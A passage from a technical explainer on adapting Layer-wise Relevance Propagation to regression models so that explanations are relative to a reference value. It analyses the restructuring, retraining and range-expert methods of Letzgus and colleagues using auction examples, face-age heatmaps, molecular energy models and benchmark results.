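f(x) − ỹ = Σ_j (a_j − ã_j) w_j + b

If the output neuron's denominator includes b, the basic rule now gives hidden neuron j a relevance of (a_j − ã_j) w_j. Before the change, its relevance was a_j w_j, whatever the value of ỹ. The size of the reduction for each neuron depends on ã, and with hundreds of hidden neurons, many choices of ã satisfy the single equation that constrains it.

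Letzgus and colleagues choose ã by a method they call flooding. They subtract the same number t from every activation and replace negative results with zero:

ã_j = (a_j − t)⁺

They then adjust t until the weighted sum equals ỹ. In the auction with bids of 1,100 and 900 dollars, the activations are 2,000 for the sum of the bids, 200 for bidder 1's lead and 0 for bidder 2's lead, and every output weight is ½. The weighted sum is 1,100 at t = 0 and falls as t rises, reaching 1,000 at t = 100, where ã = (1,900, 100, 0).

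When t is positive, the part of an activation that remains to be explained, a_j − ã_j, is the smaller of a_j and t. With t = 100, the sum neuron drops from 2,000 to 100 and the lead neuron from 200 to 100. Flooding treats large activations as coarse effects, so removing everything above t should focus the explanation on the fine variations.

With an output bias b, the original network outputs ỹ + b at the activations ã, so ã is a true reference point for ỹ only if b is zero. For example, with a reference age of 40 years and an output bias of 30, the network would output 70 at ã. Requiring Σ_j ã_j w_j = ỹ − b instead would avoid this. The two conditions are the same for the auction network, which has no output bias.

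### Turning one shifted ReLU into three ordinary ones

After this step, each hidden neuron in effect outputs ρ(z) − ã, where ρ stands for ReLU and z is the neuron's total input. Common LRP frameworks can't explain such a shifted neuron directly. Letzgus and colleagues replace it with three ordinary ReLU neurons, using the identity

ρ(z) − ã = ρ(z − ã) + ρ(−z) − ρ(−z + ã)

The table checks it for ã = 100.

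| z | ρ(z) − 100 | ρ(z − 100) | ρ(−z) | ρ(−z + 100) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| −30 | −100 | 0 | 30 | 130 | −100 |

The identity holds for every z because ρ(u) − ρ(−u) = u for any u. Setting u = z − ã gives ρ(z − ã) − ρ(−z + ã) = z − ã. Adding ρ(−z) gives ρ(z) − ã, because ρ(−z) cancels z when z is negative and is zero otherwise.

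Three copies replace each neuron in the last hidden layer. The first copy keeps the original incoming and outgoing weights, but its bias is lower by ã. The second has the signs of its incoming weights and bias flipped. The third has the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights flipped, and ã is then added to its bias. The layer becomes three times as wide but contains only ordinary neurons, so existing LRP software can handle it.

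The extra copies matter little when t is positive. For an active neuron, only ρ(z − ã) is above zero. It has the same incoming weights as the original neuron, so it divides its relevance in the same proportions if the rule leaves biases out of the denominators. Restructuring then amounts to capping each neuron's activation at t and running LRP as usual.

Inactive neurons can cause a small problem. Their reference activation ã is zero, so ρ(−z) and ρ(−z + ã) are equal and enter the output with opposite signs. In the auction, the neuron for bidder 2's lead becomes two neurons that contribute +100 and −100 dollars. The basic rule at the output neuron cancels them. The positive-only rule would ignore the −100 and give half of all the relevance to a neuron that has no effect on the result, as in the earlier example of a cancelling pair. Letzgus and colleagues use the basic rule at the output in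 their numerical tests, which avoids the problem. Leaving neurons with ã = 0 unchanged would also avoid it.

### The auction after restructuring

Letzgus and colleagues use the auction to illustrate flooding but don't calculate the bidders' scores. The sum neuron and the neuron for bidder 1's lead each keep an activation of 100 and contribute 50 dollars to the profit of 100. With a very large γ in the lower layer and biases ignored, LRP splits the sum neuron's 50 dollars in proportion to the bids, giving 27.5 to bidder 1 and 22.5 to bidder 2. It assigns all of the lead neuron's 50 dollars to bidder 1. The final scores are 77.5 for bidder 1 and 22.5 for bidder 2.

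That is closer to the right answer of 100 and 0 than the 59 and 41 from rescaling, but bidder 2 still gets more than a fifth of the profit despite adding nothing to it. Letzgus and colleagues expect restructuring to greatly reduce the influence of the sum neuron while preserving that of the lead neurons. But at this reference value, flooding also halves the lead neuron's contribution, from 100 to 50 dollars, although its share of the total rises from 9% to 50%.

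Unlike rescaling, restructuring gives results that depend on the reference value. The table shows bidder 2's share of the difference under each method, again with a very large γ.

| Reference value | Shapley value | Rescaled LRP | Restructured LRP with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 500 | 33% | 41% | 37.5% |
| 800 | 17% | 41% | 30% |
| 900 | 0% | 41% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 41% | 22.5% |

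Bidder 2's share falls only about half as far as it should. Once the reference value exceeds 900, both active neurons keep the same activation t, so the shares stop changing.

Flooding also helps if the network computes the price as bidder 2's bid plus bidder 1's lead. The activations are then 900 and 200, with output weights of 1, and t = 50 leaves 50 dollars in each neuron, so each bidder gets 50 dollars. This split is still wrong, but rescaling gave 82 of the 100 dollars to bidder 2.

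### How much depends on the choice of ã

Flooding is one of many ways to satisfy Σ_j ã_j w_j = ỹ. In the original auction network, ã = (2,000, 0, 0) also satisfies it, since half of 2,000 is 1,000. This choice removes the sum neuron's entire activation and leaves the lead neuron's unchanged, so all 100 dollars go to bidder 1. The next table compares it with flooding and two other choices. The second column lists the bids that would produce each set of reference activations.

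| Reference activations ã | Corresponding bids | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,800, 200, 0) | 1,000 and 800 | 55 | 45 |
| (1,818, 182, 0), every activation reduced by an eleventh | 1,000 and 818 | 59 | 41 |
| (1,900, 100, 0), flooding | 1,000 and 900 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| (2,000, 0, 0) | 1,000 and 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

All four rewritten networks compute the same function, and each pair of scores adds up to 100, so we can't distinguish a good choice from a bad one by comparing predictions or checking conservation. Reducing every activation in the same proportion gives the rescaled scores, so rescaling is a special case of restructuring in which ã is uninformative.

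The second column also shows why flooding falls short here. The reference activations are those of an auction with bids of 1,000 and 900, and the actual auction differs only in that bidder 1 offers 100 dollars more. Comparing the two auctions directly would give bidder 1 all the credit. But the rule for the lower layer doesn't receive the reference bids, so it divides the sum neuron's 50 dollars according to the full bids of 1,100 and 900. Bidder 2 therefore gets part of the credit, although the whole increase in that neuron came from bidder 1.

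Removing the largest activation first works here only because the average bid happens to equal the reference value, so it isn't a general solution. In a network with 256 hidden neurons, nobody can tell from the activations which ã separates the relevant effects. Flooding is a heuristic for choosing ã, and restructuring preserves the function even if the chosen value is a poor reference.

### The propagation rule still matters

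Restructuring sets the relevance of the last hidden layer, and the propagation rule then determines how that relevance is redistributed below it. In the table, the flooding reference for the auction stays the same and only the rule in the lower layer changes.

| Rule in the lower layer | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, biases included | 1,100 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Basic rule, biases ignored | 302.5 | −202.5 | 0 |
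| γ = 1, biases ignored | 112 | −12 | 0 |
| γ = 2.5, biases ignored | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Very large γ, biases ignored | 77.5 | 22.5 | 0 |

If the denominators include the biases, the basic rule's scores depend only on the function, so restructuring doesn't change them. It only moves the 1,000 dollars from the output neuron's bias to the biases of the hidden neurons. Ignoring the biases makes the scores add up to 100 but inflates them, because the lead neuron, whose contributions nearly cancel, then carries half of the relevance instead of a tenth.

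Letzgus and colleagues use γ = 2.5 in the lower layer when they compare restructuring with Shapley values, and restructuring beats rescaling throughout that benchmark. In the auction, γ = 2.5 gives a better result than a very large γ, and a value of about 1.6 would give exactly 100 and 0. This is a coincidence, because two errors offset each other. The sum neuron assigns too much to bidder 2, and at moderate values of γ the lead neuron subtracts some of the excess.

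### Explaining predicted ages with reference ages of 10, 40 and 80

Letzgus and colleagues tried restructuring on a large network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. The data set contained about 20,000 face images of 200 by 200 pixels, aligned and centred, with young people overrepresented. VGG-16, already trained to recognise objects in photographs, extracted the image features. The features then passed through a layer of 256 ReLU neurons, a dropout layer that randomly switches off neurons during training, and a linear output neuron for the age.

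The researchers chose reference ages of 10, 40 and 80 years and rewrote the top layers for each, because they considered retraining too slow for a network of this size. For the explanations, they used the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule, ignoring biases, in the fully connected layers. They also trained a classifier to decide whether a person is older than 50, to see what a conventional LRP explanation would look like.

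#### Predictions below the reference age

Ordinary flooding can fail when the prediction is lower than the reference value, as with a baby and a reference age of 40. The weighted sum then has to rise, and the natural way to raise it is to make t negative, which adds the same amount to every activation. This also raises the activations of neurons with negative weights, which lower the predicted age. If the negative weights outweigh the positive ones, the sum falls.

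For these cases, Letzgus and colleagues changed the formula to

ã_j = (a_j − t)⁺ if w_j ≤ 0, and ã_j = a_j + t/4 if w_j > 0

As t grows, neurons that lower the predicted age lose activation and those that raise it gain some. The stated purpose is to explore activation patterns associated with higher ages. Letzgus and colleagues don't explain why the increase should be a quarter of the decrease. A different fraction would give a different ã and possibly a different heatmap.

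If the seller in the auction had hoped for 1,300 dollars, the difference to explain would be −200. All output weights are positive, so the formula adds the same 133 dollars to each activation, which gives ã ≈ (2,133, 333, 133). No pair of bids could produce these activations, because both bidders would have to be in the lead. With a very large γ and biases ignored, the scores are still sensible. They come to about −103 for bidder 1 and −97 for bidder 2, while Shapley values relative to two bids of 1,300 would be −100 each. Restructuring can therefore handle a reference value above the prediction, which clipping the function can't.

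#### What the heatmaps showed

The published results cover three people aged 1, 50 and 96, each with one heatmap per reference age. Red pixels raised the predicted age relative to the reference, and blue pixels lowered it.

For the 96-year-old and a reference age of 10, almost the whole face is red. With a reference age of 80, the evidence for a higher age is concentrated around the eyes. The baby's heatmap for a reference age of 10 also centres on the eyes, but in blue. As the reference age rises, the area around the baby's hairline and hat becomes more important. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the network may associate the hat with a higher age because it resembles white hair. The 50-year-old's face has no strongly coloured regions when the reference age is 40, which they interpret as a sign that the model detected nothing unusual for that age group. The classifier's heatmaps can't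 show these distinctions because their only reference point is the boundary at 50.

This evidence is visual, and some of it would have appeared without restructuring. Across the nine heatmaps, the colours range from strong red for the oldest face and youngest reference to strong blue for the youngest face and oldest reference. The scores sum to roughly f(x) − ỹ, so rescaled plain LRP would show the same progression. The colours for the 50-year-old are faint partly because a small difference leaves few years to distribute.

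The pattern within a face changes with the reference age. Rescaling can only make a heatmap paler or swap its colours, so this change must come from restructuring. It is less clear whether restructuring improved the explanation. Three selected faces can't show how often such patterns occur, and the study didn't test how covering the eyes or the hat would change the predicted age. A later face-age study by Letzgus and colleagues, which used range experts instead, did include a test of this kind.

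The switch between formulas also makes the heatmaps harder to compare. If the predictions were close to the true ages, all three of the baby's heatmaps used the altered formula and all three of the 96-year-old's used ordinary flooding. For the 50-year-old, the formula would have changed between reference ages 40 and 80, so differences between those two heatmaps may come partly from that change.

### When large effects have small activations

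Flooding identifies coarse effects by the size of the activations, but that size is partly arbitrary. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 20 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 20 leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to the sum neuron in the auction lowers its activation from 2,000 to 100 and raises its output weight to 10. The neuron still contributes 1,000 dollars to the price, and plain LRP still gives 650 and 450. But flooding now treats it as a smaller effect than the lead neuron, whose activation is 200. The solution is t = 9.5, which leaves 95 dollars in the sum neuron and 5 in the lead neuron. The bidders then get 57 and 43, which is slightly worse than the result from rescaling.

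Capping the contributions a_j w_j instead of the activations would solve this problem, because contributions don't change when a neuron is rescaled. But it wouldn't help if the network spreads a large effect over many neurons. Suppose 20 neurons replace the sum neuron, each with an activation of 100 and an output weight of ½. Each contributes 50 dollars, less than the lead neuron's 100. Flooding caps all 21 neurons at the same level, so the general price level keeps 20 times as much relevance as the lead, and the scores are again 57 and 43.

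Letzgus and colleagues found signs of this in their tests. Restructuring had a larger advantage over rescaling in networks with 20 hidden neurons than in their standard networks, which had 256. They attribute this to the limited capacity of the small networks, which can't scatter a large component over many neurons. They also speculate that adding neurons gradually during training might keep coarse and fine effects further apart. The face network has 256 neurons in the layer that flooding changes, so it may have the same problem, but the heatmaps can't show whether it does.

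### Which networks can be rewritten

Restructuring requires a network that ends with a ReLU layer followed by a linear one. Average pooling, which replaces a group of activations with their mean, counts as linear. Letzgus and colleagues note that many modern image recognition networks have this structure. Networks that end differently need another method, as do models whose weights the user can't access.

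A network with several outputs needs a separate rewriting for each, because ã depends on the weights that lead to that output. A weather model that predicts temperature at 1,000 locations would need 1,000 versions of its top layers, even if all the reference values were the same. Flooding also starts from the activations for one input, so the search for t has to be repeated for every prediction and every reference value. Each search has one unknown and requires no further passes through the network, so it takes little computation compared with training.

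If the reference value is known before training, rewriting may be unnecessary. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, explained networks that estimate age from brain scans. Before training, they fixed the output bias at the data set's mean age, so the rest of the network had to learn how far each person's age departs from that mean. They read positive relevance scores as evidence for an above-average age and negative scores as evidence for a below-average one. As in the auction, subtracting the mean from a finished network's output bias wouldn't have the same effect.

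That reading is correct only if the output neuron's denominator includes the bias. Suppose the mean is 57 and the network estimates an age of 50, so the hidden neurons contribute −7 years in total. If the software ignores the bias, it multiplies their contributions by 50/−7 so that they add up to 50, which flips every sign.

Zero can also be a natural reference value from the start, as in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies LRP to models that control simulated muscles. Their outputs range from −1 to 1, and zero means that a muscle's activation should stay as it is. Both approaches fix one reference value for all users, so a doctor who wants to know why a brain looks 65 years old rather than 60 would still need to change it after training.

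## Can training new top layers do better?

Restructuring uses a rule of thumb to choose which hidden activations represent the reference value. Letzgus and colleagues also propose retraining, which leaves that choice to a training algorithm. A second network learns to output f(x) − ỹ, and LRP explains that network instead of the original. Retraining doesn't require the network to end in a ReLU layer and a linear layer, and it works with existing LRP software. But it needs training data and a new training run for every reference value, and the second network may compute its outputs differently from the original.

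### Training a substitute near the reference value

The substitute ĝ learns by minimising the squared error

E(θ) = Σ_n (ĝ(x_n; θ) − g(x_n))² · 1{τ⁻ ≤ g(x_n) ≤ τ⁺}

where x_n is the nth training input, θ stands for the substitute's weights and biases, and g(x_n) is again the original prediction minus the reference value. The last factor is 1 if g(x_n) lies between τ⁻ and τ⁺ and 0 otherwise, so only predictions in a band around ỹ count. With ỹ = 1,000 dollars, τ⁻ = −300 and τ⁺ = 200, the substitute trains on auctions with prices from 700 to 1,200 dollars. It can be completely wrong about a price of 5,000, which leaves it free to specialise in small differences around 1,000.

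One could also focus on a price range by training a classifier to sort auctions into price bins, but its scores would not be in dollars. The retrained network's output and explanation are both still in dollars.

Training usually starts from the original network's weights, so the substitute's output is initially too high by ỹ on every input. The easiest correction is to lower the output bias by ỹ, but this leaves every feature's score unchanged. Letzgus and colleagues therefore freeze the output bias at its original value or penalize changes to it, so that the hidden layers have to account for the missing 1,000 dollars.

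Freezing that bias doesn't rule out every trivial solution. A hidden neuron with a bias of 1,000 and no incoming weights outputs 1,000 for every auction. With an outgoing weight of −1, it acts as a bias of −1,000 in the next layer, and if the denominators include the biases, the bidders get their old, uninformative scores of 650 and 450. The network from the earlier example that subtracts 1,000 from each bid before comparing them would give the correct 100 and 0. When the band starts at τ⁻ = 0, both networks have an error of zero, so the training objective doesn't favour either. When the band extends below zero, the network with the uninformative scores has the lower error, because the one with the correct scores outputs 0 where g is negative.

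A more cautious option is to freeze all the weights and the output bias and train only the biases in the layers below. In the auction network, this could give the sum neuron a bias of −2,000. Since its output weight is ½, the price falls by 1,000. For bids of 1,100 and 900, LRP with a very large γ then assigns 100 dollars to bidder 1 and nothing to bidder 2. But the new network is correct only if the bids add up to at least 2,000. For bids of 1,100 and 500, it outputs 300 instead of 100. Training fewer parameters keeps the substitute close to the original but may not let it compute the difference.

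### When the substitute uses other features

Two networks can make the same predictions using different features. Suppose every house worth about a million dollars in the retraining data has both a sea view and a large garden, and the original network relies on the view. The substitute could rely on the garden instead without making any more errors. An explanation would then assign relevance to the garden, which did not contribute to the original prediction.

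Letzgus and colleagues call this danger Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. If the retraining data are too limited, the substitute can pick up a false cue that the original never used. It can also unlearn a false cue that the original does use. This may be worse for someone checking whether a model is safe to deploy, because the explanation then looks sensible while the deployed model still has the flaw.

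A narrow band makes this more likely because it leaves fewer examples, which tend to resemble each other. Letzgus and colleagues recommend excluding examples far from the reference value only as long as the substitute still generalises well. They also advise using data whose distribution matches or resembles that of the original training set, which may be impossible if the data are private or too large to process again. Freezing the lower layers, which extract general features, helps preserve what the original network learned.

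They recommend training until the error is comparable to the original's, rather than for a fixed number of passes through the data. A comparable error is only weak evidence that the substitute has kept the original's reasoning. The formula trains the substitute to match the original network's predictions, including its mistakes, but the practical guidelines mention adjusting the training targets and reusing the original training configuration. If the targets are the true prices, a substitute may well predict prices accurately without reproducing the original's errors, and those errors are often the reason someone wants an explanation.

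### How close the two repairs come to Shapley values

The benchmark that showed the weaknesses of rescaling also tested retraining and restructuring. It uses five data sets, three of them artificial. "Max" is an auction with eight bidders, "linear" has eight features, four of which affect the output, and "friedman" is a standard problem with a nonlinear function. Of the two real data sets, one records the progress of diabetes in 442 patients with ten features each, and the other has 506 housing values from Boston with thirteen features each.

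For each data set, Letzgus and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, which explained more than 90% of the variation in the output. The substitutes started from these networks' weights. Their band had no upper limit and began 0.3 below the reference value, on a scale where the training targets run from 0 to 1.

The table shows the error for three of the data sets, with the variation over ten repeats. The reference values are again a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the output range, and an error of 1 is no better than chance.

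| Data set | Reference value | Rescaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | ¼ | 0.332 ± 0.015 | 0.276 ± 0.014 | 0.297 ± 0.016 |
| max | ½ | 0.260 ± 0.017 | 0.204 ± 0.015 | 0.210 ± 0.017 |
| max | ¾ | 0.238 ± 0.022 | 0.202 ± 0.016 | 0.198 ± 0.020 |
| friedman | ¼ | 0.207 ± 0.037 | 0.184 ± 0.038 | 0.135 ± 0.047 |
| friedman | ½ | 0.219 ± 0.044 | 0.153 ± 0.042 | 0.124 ± 0.040 |
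| friedman | ¾ | 0.271 ± 0.121 | 0.172 ± 0.105 | 0.202 ± 0.052 |
| boston | ¼ | 0.359 ± 0.029 | 0.355 ± 0.043 | 0.278 ± 0.032 |
| boston | ½ | 0.382 ± 0.041 | 0.332 ± 0.044 | 0.266 ± 0.048 |
| boston | ¾ | 0.829 ± 0.098 | 0.824 ± 0.123 | 0.615 ± 0.133 |

Across all five data sets, restructuring reduced the error by more than 22% compared with rescaling, and retraining reduced it by 17%. The benefit of retraining ranged from 3% on the Boston data to more than 27% on friedman. On average, training new layers was therefore slightly worse than rewriting the old ones. Of the fifteen combinations of data set and reference value, restructuring had the lower error in nine and retraining in six.

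Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeats. In the nine rows above, the error ranges of retraining and rescaling are clearly separate only for max at the two lower reference values. The ranges of restructuring and rescaling are separate in five rows, and the ranges of retraining and restructuring overlap in every row except Boston at the lowest reference value. Overlapping ranges don't prove that two methods are equally good. If both methods explained the same networks in each repeat, comparing them repeat by repeat might show a consistent advantage, but Letzgus and colleagues don't report such a comparison. An improvement over rescaling is plausible because both repairs had a lower average error in all fifteen cases.

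The benchmark squares its errors, so the remaining errors are also larger than they look. An error of 0.20 means the scores typically miss the Shapley values by about 45% as much as random scores do. For Boston at the highest reference value, the scores after retraining still miss by about 91% as much as random scores.

The test measures agreement with clipped Shapley values, which has the advantage of checking the size of each score as well as the ranking of the features. But part of the measured error may be reasonable disagreement, as with the building and its garden. The test also covers only small networks with at most thirteen inputs.

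### Chemical bonds and a different function

Letzgus and colleagues also tried retraining on a practical problem, predicting the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. Chemists expect most of this energy to come from the bonds, and double bonds to contribute more than single ones. The researchers used SchNet, a neural network that represents a molecule as a graph of interacting atoms. They applied a variant of LRP for such graphs to assign relevance to chains of neighbouring atoms, then added up the relevance for each atom and bond.

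Plain LRP explains why the energy isn't zero, and every atom in a molecule raises it. To remove this general contribution, the researchers chose a reference value based on the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. They expected that a substitute trained relative to this value would give individual atoms a relevance close to zero, so that differences between bonds would stand out.

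In paracetamol, plain LRP assigned much of the relevance to the atoms, and the types of bond were hard to tell apart. After retraining, the double bond and the ring of carbon atoms stood out, while single bonds received little relevance. Similarly, across 100 molecules drawn at random from QM9, a standard collection of small molecules, the atoms contributed most of the energy in the original model and less in the retrained one. Both models assigned more relevance to higher-order bonds, so plain LRP already ranked the bonds correctly, but the atoms' large scores obscured the ranking. The published averages are in arbitrary units, so they don't show whether a particular bond received a realistic amount of energy.

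The researchers then took a molecule with the formula C₅H₇N₃O and stretched the bond between its oxygen atom and a carbon atom by 0.4 ångström (0.04 nanometres). Both models predicted that this would make the molecule less stable. Relevance around the stretched bond dropped sharply and even became negative in the retrained model's explanation, while the original model's explanation hardly changed.

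But the original model predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts, and the retrained one predicted 2.46. If the retrained model computed f(x) − ỹ, the two numbers would be equal, because ỹ cancels when subtracting the energy of the stretched molecule from that of the relaxed one. The two networks therefore differ by more than the offset ỹ, at least for this molecule. The heatmaps may differ partly because the retrained model's predicted change was 70% larger.

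The models' average errors, 0.017 electronvolts for the original and 0.015 for the retrained one, didn't indicate that their predictions would differ this much. QM9 contains only relaxed molecules, so neither model had learned from stretched ones. Letzgus and colleagues note the difference but emphasise that both predictions have the expected sign. They don't report the true energy change, so it isn't clear which model was closer. The retrained network may be the better choice for a chemist who wants a model with understandable explanations, but explaining its prediction of 2.46 electronvolts doesn't show why the original predicted 1.45.

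### Dividing the output among range experts

Each new reference value requires retraining. *XpertAI* (2024, last revised July 2025), by Letzgus and colleagues, instead divides the output range into intervals and adds one output, called a range expert, for each. The work won the best-paper award at a 2025 conference on explainable AI, according to *XAI 2025* (2025), a notice from BIFOLD, the researchers' own institute in Berlin.

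If every interval has width τ, expert m outputs

z_m = min(max(f(x) − mτ, 0), τ), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

so it stays at zero until the prediction reaches its interval, then rises with the prediction, and stays at τ once the prediction is above the interval. The experts fill up one after another, like the segments of a thermometer. For positive predictions, their outputs add up to f(x), provided there are enough of them to cover the range. One can make all the predictions positive by adding a constant.

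With intervals of 500 dollars, a price of 1,100 splits into 500 + 500 + 100. The table divides each part between the two bidders, who offered 1,100 and 900, using Shapley values with zero bids as the baseline.

| Range of prices | Expert's output | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,100 | 650 | 450 |

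Either bidder could have filled the lowest range alone, so they share it equally. Bidder 2's offer falls 100 dollars short of filling the middle range and doesn't reach the highest one. The ordinary scores of 650 and 450 are sums over these three explanations, so they don't show that the last 100 dollars come entirely from bidder 1.

A user asks a question by giving each expert a weight w_m:

q = Σ_m w_m z_m

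With weights of 0, 0 and 1, the question is why the price is above 1,000, and the scores are 100 and 0. With weights of 0, 1 and 1, the question is why it is above 500, and the scores are 400 and 200. For an explanation method that is linear in these outputs, such as the Shapley value, the scores for any question are a weighted sum of the experts' scores. A user can therefore compute the table once and answer further questions almost immediately. If each expert's scores add up to its output, the combined scores add up to q, and a feature that scores zero for every expert scores zero for every question.

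Weighting the experts can give the wrong scores when none of them has a boundary at the reference value. For a reference value of 900 dollars, where none of the three experts has a boundary, weights of 0, 0.2 and 1 give the correct total of 200, but the scores are 160 and 40 instead of 200 and 0. The weight of 0.2 takes a fifth of everything between 500 and 1,000, including dollars that bidder 2 could have supplied, rather than the top 100. Letzgus and colleagues also suggest weights that rise gradually around the reference value, but the scores then add up to the weighted question q instead of the difference in dollars. Someone who needs exact amounts can place a boundary at the reference value.

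### The trained experts that LRP needs

Clipping the output is enough to create experts for the Shapley value and integrated gradients, but under LRP all of these experts would get the same explanation at a different scale. Letzgus and colleagues therefore train new top layers that take the hidden activations directly and output a value s_m for each expert. They then clip s_m to between 0 and τ. The training error depends on where the correct output z_m lies:

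- max(0, s_m) if z_m = 0
- |s_m − z_m| if z_m is between 0 and τ
- max(0, τ − s_m) if z_m = τ

The expert for prices from 1,000 to 1,500 should output 100 for a price of 1,100, so an output of 130 has an error of 30. For a price of 800, any output of zero or less has no error, and for a price of 2,500, neither does any output of 500 or more. Retraining ignores examples outside its band, whereas range experts still learn which side of the interval such examples are on, though they don't have to learn how far away the examples are.

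As in retraining, a low error doesn't ensure that the new layers use the same information as the old ones. Letzgus and colleagues therefore also train the experts with randomly chosen hidden neurons switched off, at rates between 0 and 1. Suppose two hidden neurons always have the same activation and the original network uses only one of them. An expert that used only the other would make no errors on ordinary examples. But when training switches off only one of the two, the expert and the original give different outputs, so the error rises. The Shapley value averages over such combinations of present and absent inputs, so matching the original on them also brings the two networks' Shapley values closer together.

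They also found it important to freeze the output bias, for the same reason as in retraining, and recommend the simplest expert that works. If the hidden layer already separates the effects, a linear expert without a bias is enough, as it was for some of their smaller data sets. Otherwise they suggest adding neurons and reducing the penalty on large weights step by step. Fine-tuning copies of the original top layers at a low learning rate often worked better than adding new layers, because the result stays close to the original model.

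The auction shows why keeping the original's reasoning can conflict with separating its effects. One possible expert keeps the hidden layer and reconstructs bidder 1's offer as half the sum plus half of bidder 1's lead minus half of bidder 2's. It does the same for bidder 2, subtracts 1,000 from both offers and outputs the larger result if it is positive. This expert is correct for every auction, even when training switches off hidden neurons. But its input for bidder 1 is 1,000 from the sum neuron plus 100 from the lead neuron, so with the bias ignored, the sum neuron gets 91 of the 100 dollars of relevance. With a very large γ in the lowest layer, the final scores are 59 and 41, the same as after simple rescaling.

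Another possible expert subtracts the 1,000 only from the sum neuron's contribution, sets negative results to zero and then adds half of each lead. It gives the right scores, 100 and 0, but its output is wrong whenever the average bid is below 1,000. Switching off hidden neurons exposes further errors. Without the sum neuron, the original top layer would output a price of 100 dollars, so the expert should output zero, but it outputs 100. Training would therefore reject this expert, even though its explanation is better. Neither network comes from *XpertAI*, and a larger hidden layer offers many more possibilities, so experiments are needed to find out whether trained experts improve explanations in practice.

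### Measuring faithfulness with the area between curves

Letzgus and colleagues evaluated range experts mainly by the area between the curves, a score that Hama, Mase and Owen proposed in 2023, rather than by comparing explanations with Shapley values. The score tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest have the largest effects on the model's output. To compute it, one replaces an input's features one at a time, in the order the explanation ranks them, with values from another input, and records the output after each step. The resulting curve runs from the prediction for the original input to the prediction for the other. A random order would on average give a roughly straight line between the two. The better the ranking, the further the curve lies from that line.

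In the earlier taxi example, the fare was 15 euros, and the scores relative to the ordinary 12-euro trip were +5 for the suitcase, 0 for distance and −2 for the vouchers. Replacing the features in this order lowers the fare from 15 to 10, leaves it at 10, and then raises it to 12. The straight line from 15 to 12 passes through 14 and 13, so the curve lies 4 and 3 euros below it, for an area of 7. In the opposite order, the fare rises to 17, stays there, and then falls to 12, so the curve lies 3 and 4 euros above the line. The two areas add up to 14.

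Ranking the features by their scores relative to an empty trip instead puts distance first with +10, then the suitcase with +5 and the vouchers with −4. The fare then goes from 15 to 15, 10 and 12. If stretches on the wrong side of the line count as negative, the area is only 2 in each direction, or 4 in total. One can therefore use the score to detect an explanation computed for the wrong reference value. To achieve this, Letzgus and colleagues drew the replacement values from real examples whose output was near the reference value. They averaged over several draws and divided by the distance between the original and the replacement.

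This test depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaled LRP gets the same result as plain LRP whenever the scaling factor is positive. An explanation could misstate every dollar amount and still do well. The benchmark with Shapley values tested those amounts.

### Gains on five data sets

Letzgus and colleagues trained three range experts for each of five data sets and explained examples from the top of the output range. For one data set, they turned a well-known collection of handwritten digits into a regression problem. They arranged images of 4s, 5s and 6s along a line so that similar ones were close together, and trained a network to predict each image's position from 0 to 1. The 4s came first, then the 5s, then the 6s, and the position within each group depended mostly on how far the digit leaned to one side.

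The next table shows how much the area between the curves increased compared with applying each method without range experts. For LRP, the variation is across five training runs.

| Data set | Gain for LRP | Gain for integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Digit regression | 50.7% ± 3.5 | 7.2% |
| Wine quality | 19.8% ± 1.2 | 10.6% |
| Friedman | 12.6% ± 0.4 | 1.9% |
| Diabetes | 3.8% ± 1.6 | 4.4% |
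| California house prices | 2.5% ± 0.9 | 9.7% |

All the changes are improvements. Letzgus and colleagues stress that LRP benefits more than integrated gradients, though this holds for only three of the five data sets. On diabetes and California house prices, integrated gradients gained more, and LRP improved by less than 4%. They attribute LRP's larger benefit to the fact that plain LRP cannot take a reference value into account, while their integrated gradients already started from the average input.

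The digit problem probably suits the method unusually well, because different parts of the output range correspond to different digits. Plain LRP mostly showed what separates the higher digits from the bottom of the scale. The experts for fives and sixes instead highlighted how far a digit leaned to the right, which lowers the output within each group. Most regression problems don't have such distinct groups. In predicting house prices, for example, houses just above 1,000 dollars aren't a different kind of object from those just below.

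Even so, the benefit didn't depend on matching the intervals to the digits. Letzgus and colleagues repeated the test with five, six and nine equally wide intervals, this time choosing each image and its replacement from the same interval. Higher values are better.

| Number of experts | LRP alone | LRP with experts | Integrated gradients alone | Integrated gradients with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
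| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.36 |

LRP improved by 40% with three range experts and by about 60% with six or nine, but integrated gradients alone did better than LRP with range experts in every row. For a network of this size, a user who only wants a faithful ranking of pixels would therefore do better to switch to integrated gradients than to train new layers for LRP. Using range experts with LRP makes more sense when the many passes that integrated gradients require are too slow, or when no suitable starting point is available.

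The researchers also tested whether the experts divide the explanation by output range. They trained six experts on the digit data and took images from the top interval. They subtracted the lower experts' scores from the original explanation, which should have left only evidence for higher values, and then blackened pixels in the order of the remaining scores. The output fell and then levelled off near the corresponding reference value, as expected if the pixels that raise the output to that value had not been blackened. These levels did not cluster at 0.33 and 0.66, the boundaries between digits, so the experts had also separated finer differences.

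### Faces, a wind turbine and wine

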